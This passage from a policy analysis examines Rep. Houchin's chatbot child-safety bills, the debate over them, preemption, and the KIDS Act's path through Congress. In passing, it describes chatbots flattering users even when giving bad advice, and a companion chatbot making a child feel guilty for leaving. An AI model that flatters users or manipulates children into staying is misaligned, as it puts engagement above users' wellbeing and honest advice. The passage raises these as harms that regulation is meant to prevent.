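The KIDS Act would also have the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, study chatbots' effects on minors' mental health for four years. The study proposal comes from the SAFE BOTs Act. It would cover benefits and risks, including effects on loneliness, anxiety, social skills, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Following the same young people over time could help show which comes first, heavy chatbot use or poor mental health.

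The schedule is unrealistic, however, because the report is due four years after the law is enacted, which leaves no time to recruit participants beforehand or analyze the results afterward. The study provisions also don't require companies to share data with the researchers. Without records of what chatbots said, NIH might find that some teenagers got worse but be unable to tell why.

Congress doesn't need to wait four years for the results before requiring a hotline number. But it could use those results to revise the weaker parts of the bill, such as the three-hour interval, for which Houchin gave no evidence in her remarks.

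### Social media accounts at 16

Houchin would go much further on social media. She told the December hearing that her RESET Act would prohibit platforms from maintaining accounts for users under 16 and require them to delete known accounts and their data. Three days later, her office described the bill quite differently, saying it would put minors into safer default settings, limit harmful algorithmic content and give parents more oversight. The office's summary does not mention an account ban.

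Houchin does object to the current age standard. At the November webcast, she said a platform had refused to delete the account of one of her children, then 13, citing the age set by the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. In March she called 13 "far too young for kids to be treated as adults in their online lives".

The RESET Act was not among the bills at the December markup, and the KIDS Act does not include it. Under the two policies as Houchin described them, the 15-year-old in the example could not have a social media account but could still talk to a companion chatbot until midnight. In her remarks, Houchin did not explain why she would ban social media at that age but require only notices, prompts and company policies for chatbots.

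## Where lawmakers, witnesses and analysts disagreed with her

Houchin's critics mostly shared her goal of making chatbots safer for children. Some thought her bills required too little of companies, while others feared that such laws would erode users' privacy or keep teenagers away from useful tools. Many were criticizing the whole package of child safety bills, so their objections don't all apply equally to her chatbot bills.

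### Notices and hotline prompts

Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and a pediatrician, spoke right after Houchin on 18 November 2025. She said companies had tried to reassure her by promising hourly reminders that a chatbot is not a real person, and a prompt to call 988, the national crisis line, when certain keywords came up. She wasn't reassured, and in the Rev transcript she describes a child who trusts a chatbot and is then supposed to "call somebody they don't know". Even the hourly reminders go beyond what the SAFE BOTs Act requires.

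Half an hour earlier, Jennifer King, the Stanford privacy researcher, who has studied disclosures, had told Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, that chatbots already carry small warnings, which people don't notice, don't read or don't take to heart. She wanted Congress to look at how companies design the products. In her written testimony, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025), King suggested that safety requirements could include limits on how long and how often people chat.

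John Torous made the best case for a notice in the same exchange. Mullin had asked him about chatbots that tell users they are licensed therapists, and he said that until better approaches exist, even "the crude thing" that reminds users they are talking to a bot is worth having. A notice can correct that false impression if the user reads it. But Schrier was worried about a child who may already know that the chatbot is software and prefers it to a person, and a reminder would probably not change that child's mind.

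The research so far supports Schrier more than Torous. It offers no clear evidence that reminders make conversations safer or that teenagers would follow a referral to a crisis line. Still, a hotline prompt takes so little effort to add that it would be worth requiring even if only a few children used it.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. King called this a possible model but wanted Congress to go further and collect users' own accounts of harm. Those accounts would help, because a count of referrals doesn't show whether anyone called. Houchin's bill doesn't require companies to report the count.

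Torous also described a design that addresses Schrier's objection more directly. He compared a safe chatbot to a self-help book. It would give general advice, stop when the conversation became too personal, and hand the user over to a human. He said some companies had begun to build such limits, though nobody had yet seen their effect. A chatbot that stops at that point no longer competes with the stranger on the phone, but if the handover fails, a child in distress may be left with nobody to talk to.

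### Parents or product design

Houchin ended her turn at the November hearing by calling for guardrails that put "parents, not platforms" in control. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the 11 December markup that platforms "cannot hide behind parental tools" to avoid making their products safer, according to the transcript Hendrix published. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said she saw no "focus on platform design" in the 18 bills, which in her view shifted responsibility to parents already "stretched thinner than ever".

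The best argument for parental control is that children differ and parents know their own. Ambrose (2026) makes this argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Ambrose wants companies to give parents simple tools to set time limits, turn off rewards for frequent use or restrict flattery, since a feature that harms one child may help another.

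But Houchin's slogan doesn't describe her own chatbot bill very well, because the SAFE BOTs Act places all its duties on companies and gives parents no new controls. Pallone and Trahan therefore had a stronger case against her rhetoric, and against other bills in the package, than against this one. Their criticism applies to it only in that its duties hardly address the features that keep a child talking.

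Pallone also warned that giving parents complete access and control could harm children in neglectful or abusive homes. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, said she couldn't yet support Sammy's Law, a bill to let parents use outside safety software on social media. She was concerned about LGBTQ teenagers without support at home and young people in states where seeking reproductive information may carry legal consequences. Schrier, who helped write the bill, said the software would alert parents to serious dangers without letting them monitor everything a child does.

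Neither of Houchin's chatbot bills gives parents access to conversations, so this objection doesn't apply to them as written. It would matter if Congress added a duty to alert parents when a child mentions suicide. That alert could save many children, but it could make things worse for a child who is afraid of a parent, and a trained counselor would be a safer first contact for that child.

As an example of what a design change can do, King said that many users objected when OpenAI released a new model and tried to make ChatGPT less flattering. The example shows that a company can change how its chatbot treats people, but may have a reason not to. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that lawmakers shouldn't ban flattery. The same finding could support a ban for children, who may need protection from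 bad advice they enjoy hearing.

### The missing duty of care

The main alternative to fixed rules was a duty of care, a general legal duty to take reasonable steps against harms from a product's design. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill about online platforms, included one. It passed the Senate in 2024 as part of a package, by 91 votes to 3, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The House left the duty out of the KIDS Act. Schrier, who had co-led an earlier House version of KOSA, called the new House version "gutted" and "toothless" at the 2 December hearing.

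Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who used to run an app company, accepted that developers should have duties but called it "lazy legislating" to leave them undefined. He asked whether an app required to take down a bullying post within a reasonable time would have two days, one day or an hour. If the law didn't say, a court would have to decide later.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the civil liberties group at the hearing, had a different objection. In the transcript Hendrix published, she says the Senate's version of KOSA would make platforms guess which content harms children and let the FTC judge their guesses, so nervous companies might remove material on LGBTQ issues or climate change. She thought the House's narrower KOSA was better on this point, though she opposed other parts of the House package.

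A duty of care for chatbots could cover behavior that Congress had not thought to list, such as a companion making a child feel guilty for leaving, which the SAFE BOTs Act doesn't address. But Obernolte is right that a company should be able to find out what the law expects. Congress could satisfy much of both demands by prohibiting specific design practices. Ambrose describes a Colorado bill, HB 1263, that prohibits giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Lawmakers could write a similar rule against manipulating users who try to leave a conversation.

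A Senate proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act, would instead require chatbot providers themselves to assess and reduce risks to children before launch, before major updates and every year, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Curtis (2026). This approach would suit a technology that changes quickly, because a new model can cause problems that nobody foresaw when the law passed. The proposal's success would depend on whether anyone outside the company checked the assessments.

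### Whether states may go further

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stronger protections, or a ceiling, which doesn't. California's SB 243 requires companies to have a plan for users who raise suicide or self-harm, while Houchin's bill mentions only suicide as the trigger for a crisis referral. Companies would have to follow both laws if the federal law set a floor, but California could lose its broader rule if it set a ceiling.

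On 2 December, Houchin said she wanted a federal standard "so that states cannot go below", though she also wanted states to be nimble. Her example was social media, where she objected to a standard of 13 in California. That objection doesn't justify stopping states from setting stricter rules, because a federal minimum age of 16 would apply to companies in California too and still let another state choose 17.

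The bills before the subcommittee went much further. Ruane said they would displace state laws that merely "relate to" the same matters. She warned that this could override a Texas law that gives all children's data extra protection, along with general consumer protection and injury claims. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, raised her state's ban on using AI for direct therapeutic purposes. Ruane replied that broad preemption would end such state efforts just as states were learning how to regulate chatbots.

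Some Republicans and a witness who supported much of the package also had doubts about preemption. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said it was the main concern of legislators in his state and asked why Congress should set a ceiling. The witness, Joel Thayer of a think tank, preferred to displace only state laws that conflict with the federal one.

Obernolte argued for a single national standard. He said Congress was trying to balance protection against freedom, and that letting 50 states each strike their own balance would favor large companies over "two people in a garage". Torous had complained in November that a patchwork of state rules was limiting the effect of regulation on mental health AI. Differing state laws do impose costs on small developers, but that is a weak reason to protect OpenAI or Google from stronger state laws. Congress could address those costs by exempting small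 companies from some requirements or giving them more time to comply.

On 11 December Houchin promised clearer preemption language for the SAFE BOTs Act, modeled on existing bipartisan bills. The new language would preserve state consumer protection laws and common law claims, which include many lawsuits over negligence or dangerous products. This answered part of Ruane's objection, but Houchin did not say whether a state could still pass a stronger chatbot law. No one spoke against her bill that day, and the subcommittee approved it by voice vote.

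The bipartisan talks broke down before the full committee met on 5 March 2026. The committee advanced the KIDS Act by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Pallone accused Republicans of "walking away from the stronger preemption standards" in earlier drafts, Axios reported, and said the bills would leave children less safe online.

By June, Pallone and the Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, had reached a compromise, which the House passed on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The two men welcomed its passage together in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026). Kathy Castor, who in December had called the House versions of two major bills "a gift to the big tech companies", now called the package a "meaningful step".

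Pallone said the new preemption language was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*. If he is right, the compromise is closer to what Houchin described on 2 December than the bills she supported at the time were.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said the package's language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, but Castor said it preserved parents' ability to seek justice in court. For chatbots, the House-passed text supports Castor's view because it leaves state product liability claims in place. Judges would still have to decide how the language applied to each state law and lawsuit.

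### Whether such rules go too far

Ambrose thinks lawmakers are repeating mistakes they made with social media. Age verification can force adults as well as children to reveal their identity, and some adults have no government ID. Ambrose would let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark and block the child.

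Content restrictions also require somebody to decide what is harmful. Ambrose argues that if the government decides, it may violate the First Amendment, and if companies decide, they may block useful information to avoid lawsuits. A teenager with questions about sexuality or mental health could lose a private place to ask them. Bans would also cut teenagers off from support at hours when no one else is available.

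The value of that support is uncertain. Torous told the November hearing that some people benefit from talking to chatbots, but that no well-designed, replicated research had shown that a chatbot making mental health claims meaningfully improves clinical outcomes. That lack of evidence weakens the case against a ban on companion chatbots for minors, but it doesn't show that a ban would help. Ambrose points out that children often get around bans.

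Houchin's chatbot bills contain neither a ban nor an age check, and Ambrose would accept a good part of them.

| Houchin's provision | Ambrose's position |
|---|---|
| Leaving out shopping assistants on retail sites | Supports it by name |
| FTC guidance under the AWARE Act | Presents it as a useful step |
| Crisis referrals | Supports them, with extra limits on chatbots not built to discuss suicide |
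| Ban on false professional licenses | Supports clear standards for professional services |
| Federal research on chatbots and children | Supports more research funding |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI system | Opposes it as a label most users will ignore |
| Break prompt after three hours | Opposes it and would leave the choice to companies |

Ambrose would go further than Houchin's referral rule and restrict conversations about suicide on any general-purpose chatbot not designed to handle them safely.

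Ambrose also criticizes the KIDS Act for imposing a vague duty of care. That criticism applies to the Senate's KOSA, but not to the package the House passed. White reports in *US House passes the KIDS Act* that lawmakers left the duty out after it raised concerns about censorship.

The privacy objection is harder for Houchin to dismiss. Mullin said on 2 December that the SAFE BOTs Act would need sensitive data about users' ages to be effective. Houchin's bill doesn't require companies to collect that data, but the "should have known" standard in the House-passed version may lead a cautious company to check every user's age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar concern about the package's social media rules. Supporters replied that nothing in the bill explicitly requires age verification.

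Mullin also suggested a way around part of the problem. He said chatbots shouldn't impersonate licensed professionals, whatever the user's age. The same reasoning could apply to AI notices and hotline numbers. If companies had to show them to all users, they wouldn't need to know who was a minor, and a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would see them too.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants much stricter limits than Houchin does. His GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would ban minors from AI companions and require users to verify their age. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, presents his bill and Houchin's as opposites because hers governs how chatbots treat users and his governs who may use them. Houchin is closer to Hawley on social media, where she has called for a ban on accounts for children under 16, while Ambrose opposes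 bans there too.

### The Senate

As of December 2026, the KIDS Act still appears to be waiting for a Senate vote. Around the time the House passed it, Axios reported that key senators gave it little chance in its current form. KOSA's two Senate sponsors, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, insisted on a duty of care but differed on preemption. Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted none, while Blackburn, a Republican, was working with the White House on a deal that would combine protections for children with limits on some state AI laws.

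Senators also have their own chatbot bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. It relies more on parents than Houchin's bill does, with family accounts and time limits for children under 13.

If the Senate hasn't passed the KIDS Act when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire, along with the AWARE Act and the SAFE BOTs Act. If the Senate passes a different version, the House must also approve it before that date.

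Otherwise members would have to introduce new bills in the next Congress, and both chambers would have to vote again. Houchin could reintroduce hers in January, but she would need the support of the new Democratic majority. Pallone negotiated and praised the June compromise, so Democrats might start from that text and add the duty of care.
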